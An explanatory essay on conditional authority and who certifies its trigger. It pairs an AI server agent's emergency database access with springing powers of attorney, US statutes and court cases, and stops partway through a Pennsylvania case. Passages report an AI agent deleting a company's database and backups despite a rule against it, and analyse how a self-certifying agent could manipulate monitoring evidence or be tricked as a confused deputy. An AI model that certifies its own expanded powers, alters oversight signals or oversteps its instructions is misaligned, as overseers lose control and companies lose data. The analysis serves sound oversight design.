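# Should an AI agent ever certify the conditions for its own expanded powers?

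## Conditional authority and the question of who certifies it

Conditional authority is authority that one party gives another in advance but that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. A springing power of attorney, for example, lets someone manage another person's affairs only after a later event, usually that person's incapacity. Emergency powers in constitutions work the same way, as do some of the permissions that companies now give to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands and operating other software. Someone must first determine that the condition has been met, and the party best placed to do so is often the one whose powers will grow as a result.

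In the law of agency, the principal is the person or organisation whose authority is being used, and the agent is whoever acts with that authority. An "AI agent" is a machine in the agent's role.

### An outage at night

Suppose a company has an AI agent run its servers. The agent can read logs, performance figures and databases but cannot change them, with one exception. If the site is down and the on-call engineer is unreachable, the agent gains write access to the production database, which holds customers' live accounts and orders. One night the agent's checks of the site begin to fail, and the engineer does not answer a page. Who decides whether both conditions hold?

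Most of this setting already exists. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a read-only agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. One alarm fired at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, and the agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. The on-call engineer read it and typed a one-sentence decision. *SuperDRI* describes a comparable system that Microsoft runs on its cloud databases. Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues built it from the records of more than 1,300 real incidents, and it too sends only read-only queries. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reported in December that such agents are changing how companies direct their response to outages.

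The exception is the less usual part. Microsoft also sells an agent for keeping cloud services running, and Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that a customer can give it read access alone. When an agent set up this way needs to change something, it must ask a person with the Administrator role to lend it their permissions, even if an alert triggered its work. The company in the example wrote its exception for nights when the Administrator is asleep and cannot approve the request.

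### Grant, trigger condition, certificate and use

The example has four parts. The grant is the company's decision, made weeks earlier, to let the agent write to the database in certain circumstances. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a grant similarly, as a delegation of part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. The trigger condition is what must be true before the power takes effect, here that the site is down and the engineer is unreachable.

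The certificate is the recorded finding that the trigger condition holds, and the certifier is whoever is entitled to make that finding. The certificate might be a signed letter in a hospital, or, in the server example, an entry in the permission system that changes from "false" to "true". The use of the power is each command the agent then runs on the database. A use can be disastrous even when the certificate is sound, because the site may really be down and the repair may still be a bad one.

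The permission system opens the database based on the certificate alone, so the safeguard works only if the certificate is accurate. A certificate can report a condition that doesn't exist or miss one that does, and an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 showed both errors. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a subsystem that tests the machines that route customers' traffic and removes any that fail. That night, it began using new machines before their network settings had reached them, and routing machines that were working properly failed their tests. The failures overloaded the testing subsystem and triggered an automatic failover, which took working capacity out of service until engineers disabled the failover at 9:36 a.m.

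The reverse happened at the company's support centre, where nothing certified a real emergency. Engineers had designed the centre to bypass an account-data subsystem whenever that subsystem's responses were unsuccessful. During the outage the subsystem returned invalid responses instead of unsuccessful ones, so the bypass never engaged and customers could not open support cases until 2:40 a.m.

A certificate can become false between being issued and being used, which is how the outage began. A program that updates internet addresses checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. In this case, the program ran so slowly that a newer plan took effect before it finished, and it overwrote the new plan with the old one. The agent's certificate in the server example could also become false if the engineer rings back at 3:20, ten minutes after the agent obtained write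 access.

The wording of the trigger condition in the grant matters too. In October 2018, maintenance work cut a network link at GitHub, the code-hosting company, for 43 seconds. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) recounts that Orchestrator, the software that manages which database server takes new data, began replacing the leading servers during the break. InfoQ (2018) reported that Orchestrator redirected all new writes to the West Coast, although the East Coast data centre had accepted writes that the West Coast did not have, and that some services then stayed unavailable for 24 hours. The break would have met a trigger condition worded as "the link is broken" but not one worded as "the East Coast servers are lost".

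### Two errors

False activation occurs when the power takes effect although the trigger condition does not hold. In the server example, the agent's own network connection might fail, making a healthy site appear to be down. With the engineer asleep, the agent would gain write access and start repairing a working database. A mistake about either half of the trigger condition is enough. For example, the site may really be down, but the engineer would have answered a call to a second number.

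The opposite error is failure to activate, in which the trigger condition holds but the power takes effect too late or not at all. For example, a site goes down while the engineer is on a plane, and the only manager authorized to confirm this has silenced their phone. Customers' orders fail until breakfast, though the agent may have known how to fix the site since 3:10 a.m.

Neither error requires bad faith. Given the same evidence, reducing the risk of one usually raises the risk of the other. If the company requires four unanswered pages over half an hour before handing over the database, it will hand it over by mistake less often, but every real outage will last half an hour longer. Which error is worse depends on probabilities and losses that a company can estimate.

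### The possible certifiers

The company has a fairly short list to choose from.

- The AI agent. It reads its own monitoring, notes the unanswered page and records that both conditions hold. This is self-certification: a finding by the party whose powers grow as a result.
- A person the agent reports to, such as the engineering manager. Microsoft's product works roughly this way. The weakness is plain, since the company wrote the exception because its people may be out of reach.
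- A third party whom the principal names in advance, for instance an outside firm with a desk that never closes. For springing powers, the Colorado Code's *When Power of Attorney Effective* (2021) also supplies substitutes, among them physicians and judges, in case nobody named can act.
- A court. No judge will rule on an outage at three in the morning, so in this example a court could only decide afterwards whether the conditions had held.
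- A fixed mechanical test, such as failed checks from three cities plus three unanswered pages in fifteen minutes. Nobody exercises judgement on the night. Somebody did when choosing the numbers, though, and the failures at Amazon and GitHub were all failures of automatic tests.
- Several of these together. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) recommends this for human staff who need emergency access to data: more than one person must approve, the access expires by itself after a short period, and the security team gets an immediate alert.

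Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, studied a similar choice in blockchain systems, many of which have an emergency power to freeze funds or halt trading. They take from constitutional theory the question of whether a threshold can detect an emergency or an institution must declare one. They sort the systems by who can trigger the power: a fixed set of keyholders, a council with a limited mandate, or a vote of the community. Across 705 documented attacks, the time needed to contain the damage varied systematically with the type of authority. They describe a trade-off in which a few keyholders can respond quickly but look arbitrary, while a vote carries legitimacy but may come too late. A keyholder in such a system decides both that there is an emergency and that the freeze should begin, so these results cover certifying the condition and using the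 power together.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design that rules out self-certification by AI agents. A gatekeeper program checks every change an agent tries to make, and only certified human operators can sign an emergency override. The agent never has access to the credentials needed to sign one. However, the override cannot activate when no operator answers.

### For and against self-certification

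The agent is present when the alarm fires and is well informed. Somarouthu notes that at 2:33 a.m. a human investigation would not have started. A week earlier, the same system had faced an alarm that looked like a model-wide capacity shortage. The agent matched every error to its routing record and found that 96.5 percent came from two of the isolated groups of servers. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done this, but not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts. Speed also matters, because a certificate that arrives after an hour of lost orders is already a partial failure to activate. Any other certifier woken at that hour would probably start by reading the agent's summary, which limits how much a second opinion adds.

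However, the agent gains from certifying that the conditions are met. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots need not care about money, but "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize." An agent with the task of restoring service can do more towards it with write access than without. It gets that access if it finds that the engineer is unreachable, whereas finding that it is too early to tell leaves the task undone. The agent therefore has a conflict of interest in every respect that matters here, whether or not it has anything like a motive.

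Kolt also argues that harm from AI agents often comes from incompetence, where harm from human agents comes from disloyalty. This makes self-certification seem less sinister but no safer, because an agent that misreads the logs can issue the wrong certificate and make the wrong repair through the same mistake. A separate certifier has a chance to stop it. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that AI is superhuman at reading logs but still confuses correlation with causation. An agent can largely tell whether a site is down by reading, but deciding what to write to the database requires understanding the cause, so Palcuie's experience supports relying on the agent to report the outage more than to decide the repair.

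The agent may also control the evidence for the condition it certifies. Whether someone is "unreachable" depends partly on how hard the agent tried, which could mean one page to one phone or calls to three numbers over twenty minutes. The agent may be able to influence the evidence of an outage as well. Microsoft gives its agent a role called Monitoring Contributor at every permission level, including read-only, and lists closing alerts and updating monitoring settings among the role's powers. An agent with such a role cannot touch the database, but it can change the monitoring that anyone else would use to judge whether the site is down. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also warns of the "confused deputy", an agent with valid credentials that an attacker tricks into misusing them. If the agent certifies its own trigger condition, an attacker who can feed it convincing false evidence gains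 access to the database through it.

Zhou and Zhang argue that information can guide a decision even if its source has no authority to enlarge the grant. In their example, a workflow asks a source only whether a draft has approval for release, yes or no. Even a one-word answer can send confidential data outside the company, so the system must check that the source was entitled to give it. On this view, the agent's logs can always be used as evidence, but its "yes" counts as a certificate only if the company chose in advance to treat it as one.

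When a condition exists only in an agent's instructions, the agent certifies by default whether it has been met. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the entire production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported that the agent's instructions forbade destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Only the agent was in a position to determine whether someone had asked, and the deletion went through despite the rule.

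### Expanding powers and approving an action

Issuing a certificate of this kind differs from approving a single action. In Microsoft's product, according to *Agent Permissions*, an Administrator sees an "Approve action" button when the agent already has the necessary permission but needs consent for a step, and a "Grant permissions" button when it needs to borrow the Administrator's own permissions. In a long investigation, the borrowed permissions cover every operation until the task ends. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a trading agent that may place orders of up to $10,000. The limit is part of the agent's standing authority, and checking a particular order is a separate decision.

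Approving an action and certifying a condition require different knowledge. Someone who approves an action can examine it, whether it is restarting a service or deleting rows. Someone who certifies that the site is down and the engineer unreachable has no specific action to examine, because the certificate will cover commands that nobody has proposed yet. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second AI model approves a coding agent's actions, therefore addresses a related but different problem. A company could use both safeguards, requiring a certificate to open the database and an approval for each write, provided that the approver is available.

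An expansion of powers also has to end. Elem and Talmon point to Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948, partly because other laws depend on it. In the server example, the grant should specify whether write access ends when the site recovers, when the engineer calls back or after an hour. In the first two cases, someone must also certify that the event has happened.

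### What human practice can teach

Agents have acted for absent or incapable principals for centuries, often with something to gain, and statutes, medical procedures and lawsuits record what went wrong. Some of the rules closely fit the server example. Kolt cites the American rule that an agent may appoint a helper without the principal's consent in an emergency, when communication is not feasible and the principal's interests need protecting. The older doctrine of agency of necessity lets someone looking after another's property bind the owner to a contract if the situation makes it necessary, the owner is nearly impossible to contact and the agent acts in good faith. Under both rules, the agent decides whether there is an emergency, and a court may review that decision later.

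An AI agent fits this pattern badly in three respects. One is that it can exist in many copies. Somarouthu's system starts a new session for every ticket, and it needed a shared tracker so that ten agents watching the same incident would file one report instead of ten. Agreement among ten copies is closer to one opinion than to ten, and a flaw in how a widely used model judges outages could open databases at many companies on the same night. Somarouthu's team sends its most ambiguous decisions to models from three providers, which helps to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

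An AI agent can also finish an action before anyone objects. A relative who wrongly declares a parent incapable still needs days or weeks to sell the house, and a sibling or a bank may notice in that time. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

The comparison is weakest on personal liability. The law can let a human agent judge first because that agent may later be held liable for a false finding. As Kolt observes, AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison term could deter one. The company that deployed the agent may have to pay, which gives it a strong reason to write the grant carefully, but nobody there is watching when the agent makes the finding.

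## The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which lets the agent certify

A power of attorney is a document in which a principal authorises an agent to deal with their money and property. When the agent signs a contract or sells a house under it, the deal binds the principal as if the principal had signed. Older documents call the agent an "attorney-in-fact", but the agent is usually a relative and need not be a lawyer. The principal can still act too, so while both are well, either can write cheques on the same account.

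Under the old common law, the agent's authority ended when the principal lost mental capacity, because the agent stood in for the principal and could not do what the principal no longer legally could. The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia's *Report on the Enduring Power of Attorney* (1990) reproduces a London law society's observation that the rule came from a time when a doctor either had certified a man insane or had not. The elderly people whose affairs now reached the courts had declined so slowly that nobody could name the day they lost capacity.

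The rule also failed the people most likely to want a power of attorney. Clients who felt their minds weakening would ask a solicitor for one, and the solicitor had to explain that it would lapse at the moment they wanted it to start. Many agents kept acting after the power lapsed, at the risk of personal liability. The English Law Commission thought these agents performed a valuable service, because the court responsible for incapable people could not have coped with the extra cases.

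The durable power of attorney, which survives the principal's incapacity, solved this. *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship* (Whitton, 2007) traces it to a Virginia statute and then to the Uniform Probate Code, which offered it from 1969 as a cheap alternative to a trust or a court-appointed guardian. A durable power usually takes effect on signing, so nobody has to establish when the incapacity began. A springing power prevents the agent from acting until a stated event occurs, but someone has to certify that it has occurred.

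### Section 109

The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) is a model statute that settles, among other things, who the certifier should be. It comes from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of lawyers whom the American states appoint to draft laws for their legislatures to adopt. Each section has an official comment, which courts may use to interpret it. Colorado enacted section 109 in 2009, and the Colorado Code reprints the comment beneath it.

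Unless the document says otherwise, the agent's authority starts when the principal signs (section 109) and continues through the principal's incapacity (section 104). A principal who wants the authority to wait for an event has to say so in the document.

Under Section 109, a principal who makes the power of attorney take effect on a future event may also name one or more people to determine "in a writing or other record" (the certificate) that the event has occurred. The section refers only to "persons", but according to the comment the principal may authorise "the agent or someone else". The section adds no conditions for an agent who certifies, so the agent need not obtain a doctor's opinion, find a second signatory or tell the family unless the document requires it.

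If the trigger condition is incapacity and the principal named nobody to certify it, or the named person is unable or unwilling to decide, the certifier depends on why the principal cannot manage their property. If the cause is an impairment in taking in information, or in making or communicating decisions, a physician certifies, or a licensed psychologist in states that allow it. If the principal is missing, in detention or unable to return to the United States, a lawyer, a judge or an appropriate government official certifies. The comment gives State Department officers and police officers as examples of such officials.

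So if the principal names no one to certify incapacity, the Act assigns the decision to someone other than the agent. An agent can certify its own authority under section 109 only if the principal chose that. The fallback covers only incapacity, so if a power depends on some other event and the document names no certifier, section 109 does not supply one.

The comment also limits the fallback to cases where nobody has yet made a finding, and nobody can use it to challenge the finding of the certifier the principal named. Suppose a father names his daughter as both agent and certifier. If she certifies in writing that he can no longer manage his affairs, a letter from his doctor disagreeing does not cancel her certificate. The father can revoke the power if he still has capacity and knows what she has done, and a brother who objects can go to court.

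If a daughter declines to certify that her father is incapacitated, it may be unclear whether a physician can make the determination instead. If she has considered the matter and concluded that he is well, she has arguably made a finding, which a physician may not override. If she will not answer, she is "unwilling" and a physician may decide. Section 109 does not require her to record a negative finding, so an outsider may be unable to tell which has happened.

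### What a bank may rely on

A bank clerk cannot see whether a customer has lost capacity. The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia suggested asking whether a stranger could verify the triggering event objectively, easily and without depending on the agent. It gave incapacity, the trigger many principals want, as an example that fails this test. A bank would be justified in treating an agent whose power depends on incapacity with great caution, and the principal's plan could then fail even if the power was legally in force.

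New York dealt with this in 1988 by making the certificate decisive. Its Law Revision Commission reasoned that banks would stay reluctant unless the method of proof was conclusive. Under the statute now on the New York State Senate's website, the named person's written declaration is still enough "without regard to whether the specified contingency has occurred", so the power takes effect even if the declaration is wrong. The commission pointed out that the principal could choose one person to make the declaration and another to act as agent, since someone who can judge the principal's abilities accurately may manage money poorly.

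NCCUSL's Uniform Power of Attorney Act similarly protects banks that rely on the agent. Under section 119, a bank that accepts a notarised power in good faith may treat the agent's authority as valid unless it actually knows otherwise. The bank may also ask the agent to certify, under penalty of perjury, any fact about the principal, the agent or the power, and may rely on the answer "without further investigation". Section 302 provides an optional form on which the agent of a springing power certifies that, to the agent's knowledge, "the event or contingency has occurred".

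The certificate under section 109 brings the power into effect, and the agent uses this form to assure the bank that this has already happened. But section 119 does not require the bank to ask for the certificate. Suppose a mother names her doctor as certifier so that her son can't make the decision. The son could sign the form before the doctor has certified anything, and a bank that didn't know this could release her savings to him. He would face a perjury charge and a claim for the money, but the bank would be protected.

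Under section 119, a bank that acts through employees is also treated as knowing only what the employee handling the transaction knows. If a manager at another branch spoke to the mother last week and found her lucid, that does not count. The drafters deliberately put the risk of an invalid power on the principal, because a power of attorney that banks refuse is no use as an alternative to guardianship. As a result, even a principal who chose an independent certifier may depend on the agent's own word at the bank.

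### If the agent can be trusted later, why not now?

The drafters would prefer that principals not use springing powers. They argue in the comment to section 109 that an agent trusted with a springing power should be trustworthy enough to hold an immediate one. Whitton, the Act's reporter (its lead drafter), calls the springing arrangement a "fundamental irony" because the principal withholds power while able to watch the agent and correct mistakes, then hands it over once unable to do either. Whitton argues that a principal who would not trust the agent with the power today should reconsider the choice of agent.

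Whitton adds that an immediate power has practical advantages. It covers a broken hip or a trip abroad, neither of which amounts to incapacity. It lets the agent take over gradually as the principal declines, without the stigma of a formal finding. It also gives the principal a trial period, when they can still choose somebody else if the agent pays the bills late or ignores instructions.

Applied to the company in the server example, the argument would be that an AI agent fit to write to the production database at three in the morning, with nobody watching, should also be fit to do so at three in the afternoon with the engineer at the next desk. This argument has some merit, because a company that has never let the agent write under supervision will first learn how well it does so during an outage.

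But the argument leaves out how long the principal is exposed and that an agent's trustworthiness can change. Someone who signs an immediate power at 60 and loses capacity at 85 gives the agent 25 years of access before it is needed. Over that time an honest agent may run into debt or fall out with the family. Section 110 of the Act accounts for one such change by ending a spouse's authority as agent, by default, when either spouse files for divorce. A principal may reasonably trust someone enough to act during incapacity, when there is no alternative, and still not want to run the risk earlier.

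A principal can want a dormant power without distrusting the agent. The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia compared such a power to a will, which gives the executor no powers while the testator is alive. Nobody takes that as an insult, because the powers aren't needed yet. The uniform Act's comment suggests a similar motive, that principals want privacy and hope never to need an agent.

New York's commission observed that many people in good health were reluctant to sign an immediate power because they felt they were surrendering control. They put it off until they lost the capacity to sign, and a court had to appoint someone. For these people, the realistic alternative to a springing power was not having a power of attorney.

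The trust argument is much stronger when the agent is also the certifier. An agent willing to steal from the principal would presumably be willing to sign a false certificate first, so a springing power that the agent certifies offers little protection against dishonesty. It may still restrain an honest agent, who has to put a finding in writing before acting. An independent certifier does protect the principal, because a dishonest agent must deceive or evade a second person. The drafters' comment does not distinguish between the two arrangements.

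### The 2002 survey

The evidence on what principals prefer is thin. In 2002 the Joint Editorial Board for Uniform Trust and Estate Acts, a law-reform body, surveyed lawyers through state bar associations and specialist groups in probate and elder law. It received 371 replies from 44 jurisdictions. According to NCCUSL, 61 percent of respondents said their clients preferred immediate powers, 23 percent said their clients preferred springing powers, and 16 percent saw no trend. Eighty-nine percent said a statute should authorise springing powers.

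The first three figures describe lawyers' impressions of their clients. They do not show that 23 percent of principals want a springing power, and a lawyer who recommends immediate powers will probably find that clients come to prefer them. The figures also leave out people who fill in a form without a lawyer. The 89 percent is easier to interpret because these lawyers gave their own opinion. Many who saw their clients choose immediate powers evidently still wanted springing powers to be available. More than 70 percent also wanted the statute to provide a way to confirm that a contingent power had taken effect.

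### Doctors, medical records and banks

A springing power can fail to take effect even when the principal is plainly incapacitated, because no one signs the certificate. Section 109 lets a physician certify incapacity but does not require any physician to examine the principal or sign. A doctor may hesitate for fear of liability. The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia raised this concern when it discussed asking a third person to hold the document until it was needed. That person might be liable for misjudging the principal's mental state, and it was unclear to whom they owed a duty of care. Courts have also heard cases in which agents used their powers without the certificate the document required.

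A second obstacle is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which restricts what American doctors and hospitals may disclose about a patient. To show that the principal is incapacitated, an agent may need medical records before the power that might give access to them takes effect. Section 109(d) addresses this by letting the certifier whom the principal named act as the principal's personal representative under HIPAA. The certifier can then see the records and talk to the doctor, but gains no right to make medical decisions.

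This solution applies only to a certifier named in the document. If the principal named nobody, section 109(d) gives the agent no right to the medical records, which is the fallback's main weakness. An agent who is the certifier needs access to the records before finding the principal incapacitated. A principal who chose a springing power for privacy therefore gives the agent access to their medical records while their bank statements are still private.

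Finally, the agent has to get a bank to accept the power. In the 2002 survey, 63 percent of the lawyers reported occasional difficulty in getting powers of attorney accepted, and 17 percent reported frequent difficulty. These figures cover powers of every kind, including those with no trigger to prove. Under Section 120, a bank has seven business days to accept a notarised power or ask for the agent's certification, a translation or a lawyer's opinion. It has five more to accept the power after it receives what it asked for. If a bank wrongly refuses, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the other side's legal fees.

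Even a bank that meets both deadlines can therefore take twelve business days, plus the time the agent needs to produce the papers. Section 120 also lets a bank refuse if it believes in good faith that the agent lacks authority, even if the agent has certified the facts. That exception matters more for springing powers, because a bank can honestly doubt that the principal has lost capacity. States may also choose a version of section 120 that penalises only refusals of the statutory form and certain military powers of attorney.

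### Florida's ban

Florida rewrote its law in 2011, largely following the uniform Act but banning new springing powers. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2011) records a 115 to 0 House vote and the governor's approval on 21 June. A power signed on or after 1 October 2011 must be usable as soon as the principal signs it. The Florida Senate's *When power of attorney is effective* (2025) still includes the ban.

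The exception is for service members, who may sign a power in advance that takes effect on deployment, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2011). Deployment is fairly easy to certify because the armed forces order it and nobody has to assess anyone's mental capacity. Florida also preserved springing powers signed before October 2011. One that depends on incapacity takes effect when the agent delivers a physician's affidavit. The text published by the Florida Senate requires the affidavit to come from the primary physician responsible for the principal's care, whereas section 109 allows any physician.

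Florida's ban eliminates the need for certification by removing the condition, but it is broader than necessary. It also makes a power that starts on a fixed date ineffective, though no one has to judge whether that date has arrived. A Florida resident who signs an old springing form today may believe they have planned for incapacity when the document will never take effect.

### Checks after the agent has acted

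The Act relies mainly on checks that come after a false activation. Section 114 requires every agent to act in good faith, within the authority granted, and according to what the agent knows of the principal's reasonable expectations. The power of attorney cannot waive these duties. By default, the agent must also be loyal, avoid conflicts of interest that impair impartial judgement, take ordinary care and keep records. An agent who knowingly uses a springing power before its trigger occurs acts outside the authority granted.

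The agent may nonetheless have a personal stake. Under Section 114, an agent who acts carefully and in the principal's best interest is not liable merely for benefiting from an act or having a conflicting interest. According to NCCUSL's comment, this is because most agents are family members, who often own property jointly with the principal or expect to inherit. A rule against interested agents would exclude most of the people whom principals want as agents.

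Under section 116, many people may ask a court to review the agent's conduct, including the principal, close relatives, likely heirs, caregivers, protective agencies and a bank asked to accept the power. The court must dismiss the case if the principal asks, unless it finds that the principal lacks the capacity to revoke the power. An agent who has broken the Act's rules must restore the principal's property to the value it would have had without the breach, and repay any legal fees taken from it. The principal can excuse some breaches in advance, but not dishonesty or reckless indifference.

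The duties in section 114 fall only on agents, so an agent who certifies is more accountable under the Act than an independent certifier, such as a doctor or friend. This is a reason to let a human agent certify, but not an AI agent, for which personal liability means little.

Liability also depends on somebody noticing the abuse. An agent must produce accounts only when a court, the principal or one of a few other parties asks for them, and then has 30 days, with another 30 if there is reason for delay. Whitton concedes that power-of-attorney statutes generally provide for no monitoring by anyone but the principal, who may be unable to do it by then. In the 2002 survey, 53 percent of the lawyers had come across fewer than five cases of abuse, but no national system tracked it and victims often did not report it.

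Some states had gone further when Whitton wrote. North Carolina required the agent of an incapacitated principal to register the power and file yearly accounts with a court, unless the principal had waived the accounts. In Utah, an agent who determined that the principal had become incapacitated had to notify all interested persons. Whitton opposed compulsory court accounts, arguing that they would often lead to the incapacity hearing that the principal had signed the document to avoid.

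States also differ on what the agent may do while a court is deciding. Under section 108 of the uniform Act, the agent keeps its authority even after a court appoints a guardian, unless the court limits it. In Florida, a petition to determine the principal's incapacity suspends the agent's authority until the petition fails or the court allows the agent to continue. The agent can ask for emergency permission in the meantime, but must tell the court what the emergency is, which property it concerns and which power the agent wants to use.

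## Four court disputes over whether a power had been triggered

Courts usually hear about a trigger condition after somebody has used the power. By then the agent has signed a deed or a contract, and the principal is often dead or too ill to explain what they meant. The judges must decide whether the power ever took effect and how far that depends on the certificate. In the Kentucky and Illinois cases below, the judges required a doctor's written finding, which nobody had obtained in time. A Pennsylvania court upheld a house sale without such a finding. In California, two doctors had certified a man's incapacity, and he contested it.

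### Doolin v. Owen (Kentucky, 2025)

In 2015 Linda Owen Miller signed a power of attorney that would take effect "only upon my disability as confirmed by my personal physician in writing". Her personal physician was Dr Francis Weinstock. On 6 December 2017 Miller's agent, Kang, used the power to create and fund a trust, in which a trustee holds property for the benefit of someone else, in this case Marcy Doolin. The next day a district court declared Miller wholly disabled in managing her finances and partly disabled in managing her personal affairs.

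Miller died in September 2022, and the following April Doolin asked a court to confirm her rights under the trust. Miller's brother David Owen, who was administering the estate, argued that Kang had lacked the authority to create it. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case because the record contained no written confirmation from Weinstock that predated the trust. In *Marcy Doolin v. David L. Owen*, Judge McNeill (2025) wrote for a unanimous Court of Appeals that the trust was void *ab initio*, meaning it had never legally existed.

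The trial court presumed that Miller was disabled when Kang acted, given the judgment a day later, so the outcome did not depend on any doubt about her health. Doolin then submitted more evidence: an MRI report from eleven weeks before the trust, and a report by a physician on the team that had assessed Miller for the disability case. The trial court accepted that this evidence tended to establish her disability but ruled that it did not change the outcome, because the question was whether Kang had properly used the power. Doolin also argued that Weinstock's name on some of the documents implied the doctor's agreement, but the court would not accept an inference in place of a written confirmation. On the eve of a hearing in January 2025, Doolin filed seven pages of Weinstock's records, which did not contain the confirmation.

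Miller's wording made the certificate part of the trigger condition, so her disability alone was not enough. She could have made the power effective "upon my disability" and allowed any evidence as proof. Doolin complained that requiring the certificate put form over substance. The complaint has some force, because a court had found Miller disabled after a formal proceeding, which is more searching than a letter from a family doctor. But Miller had chosen Weinstock as her certifier, presumably because Weinstock knew her, and a court that accepted other doctors' opinions would have replaced her choice with its own.

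Two other attempts also failed. There appears to have been a second power of attorney, from 2016, without the strict requirement, but Kang had created the trust under the 2015 document. Doolin also asked the court to rewrite the trust to match what she said Miller had intended. McNeill answered that any rewriting would have to start with the power of attorney, whose language was clear.

The opinion is unpublished, which limits its weight as a precedent. The Supreme Court of Kentucky's *Discretionary Review Granted* (2025), a list of pending cases that the court has agreed to hear, did not include Doolin's as of 20 November 2025. The list does not show whether she asked for review, because it includes only requests that the court granted.

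Doolin never produced a letter from Weinstock, so the Kentucky judges did not have to rule on one written years after the event. The Illinois Supreme Court had faced nearly the same question in 2017.

### In re Estate of Shelton (Illinois, 2017)

In 2005, Thomas Shelton and his wife, Doris, each signed a power of attorney naming the other as agent, their son Rodney as successor and their daughter Ruth Ann as next in line. Rodney would take over if the first agent died, resigned, refused to serve or became incompetent. The documents treated a person as incompetent "if and while" they were a minor, a court had found them incompetent or disabled, or they could not give business matters prompt and intelligent consideration, "as certified by a licensed physician".

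A certificate about Doris would therefore have replaced Thomas's agent with another, although nobody was judging the capacity of Thomas, the principal.

On 1 December 2011 Thomas transferred two plots of farmland to Rodney and Rodney's wife. Thomas owned one plot alone and the other jointly with Doris, so he signed the second deed both for himself and as Doris's agent. Both parents died in late 2012. Ruth Ann, the executor of both estates, sued her brother on behalf of each.

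The claim for Thomas's estate relied on an Illinois rule that presumes fraud when a principal's property passes to the agent. The agent must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that the deal was fair and did not result from undue influence. Rodney was only a successor agent, but Ruth Ann argued that if Doris was already incompetent in December 2011, Rodney had become Thomas's agent and had to justify taking the land.

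To prove it, she filed a report from Dr Daniel Jurak, who had treated Doris. He wrote that Doris became confused in March 2011, was diagnosed with dementia in October, and was incompetent on the day of the deeds. He signed the report on 30 January 2014, more than two years after the deeds and more than a year after Doris died.

Justice Burke (2017), in *In re Estate of Thomas F. Shelton*, held for a unanimous court that the report came too late. Burke adopted the lower appellate court's reading of "if and while", under which a doctor's certificate ends the first agent's authority from the date of the certificate until someone rescinds it. Nothing in the document suggested that a certificate could apply retroactively. Jurak may have been right about Doris's condition in December 2011, but his report could not change who had been Thomas's agent then.

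Burke relied on the wording, but a practical argument supports the same result. If a doctor could certify in 2014 that Doris had lost her position as agent in 2011, anything she had signed for Thomas in between would be open to challenge. A buyer or a bank could not have known this at the time.

The estate objected that heirs often discover a suspicious transfer only after the principal has died and can no longer be examined by a doctor. Burke replied that, even if so, a court could not add terms to the document. The objection is serious because, before the deeds, the people most likely to ask a doctor for a certificate were family members, and one of them was about to receive the land.

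#### Duties that never began

Because there was no certificate, Rodney had neither power over Thomas's property nor the agent's duties to Thomas that would have come with it. Ruth Ann argued in the alternative that being named as successor was enough to create the duties. Burke disagreed because, under the Illinois statute, duties follow from the authority to act, and a successor has no authority until the first agent drops out. The rule is stricter for a first-named agent, whose relationship of trust begins when the principal signs, under earlier Illinois decisions that Burke cited. One of those decisions applied this rule even to a power that was not yet active.

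The Shelton case shows that someone can gain from a missing certificate as well as from a false one. As long as no doctor had certified Doris, Rodney could receive farmland from his father without having to show that the transfer was fair. Burke did not find that Rodney had avoided a certificate. The courts dismissed the claims without a trial, so nobody tested whether the transfer was fair.

The server example could have the same gap. If the company required the AI agent to log its reasons and submit to a review only while emergency access was in force, an agent that made the same repair with its ordinary permissions would escape both requirements. A company can avoid this by imposing the duties from the day of the grant, as Illinois does for first-named agents.

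The claim for Doris's estate failed for a different reason. An Illinois statute requires an agent who knows of another agent's breach to tell the principal or, if the principal is incapacitated, act to protect them. Ruth Ann alleged that Thomas had breached his duty to Doris by giving away her share of the farm when she needed the income, and that Rodney had done nothing about it. But Thomas was Doris's first agent, and on the date of the deeds he had not died, resigned, refused to serve or become incompetent. Rodney was therefore not yet her agent, and a certificate about Doris would not have made him one. The lower appellate court had let the claim go ahead because the section is headed "Successor agents". Burke reversed that ruling because the section imposes the duty on an "agent".

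Burke did not address whether Thomas had the authority to sign the second deed for Doris. According to Burke, her power of attorney named him to act for her "after she became disabled", but no doctor or court had found her disabled when he signed away her share. The definition of incompetence applied only to the paragraph on successors, so Thomas's own authority may have required less proof. Still, the family's position was awkward, because it was unclear why Thomas could sign for Doris if she was well, or why he was still her agent if she was not.

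### Stecker v. Goosley (Pennsylvania, 2021)

In October 2013 Mercedes Goosley signed a power of attorney naming her son Joseph as agent. Joseph had bought the form online to save money. Under a standard clause in the form, the power would take effect only if Mercedes became unable to manage her finances, starting on the date a physician confirmed this in writing. No physician ever did. Joseph testified that he had not known about the clause, and he handled his mother's affairs for years as if it did not exist.

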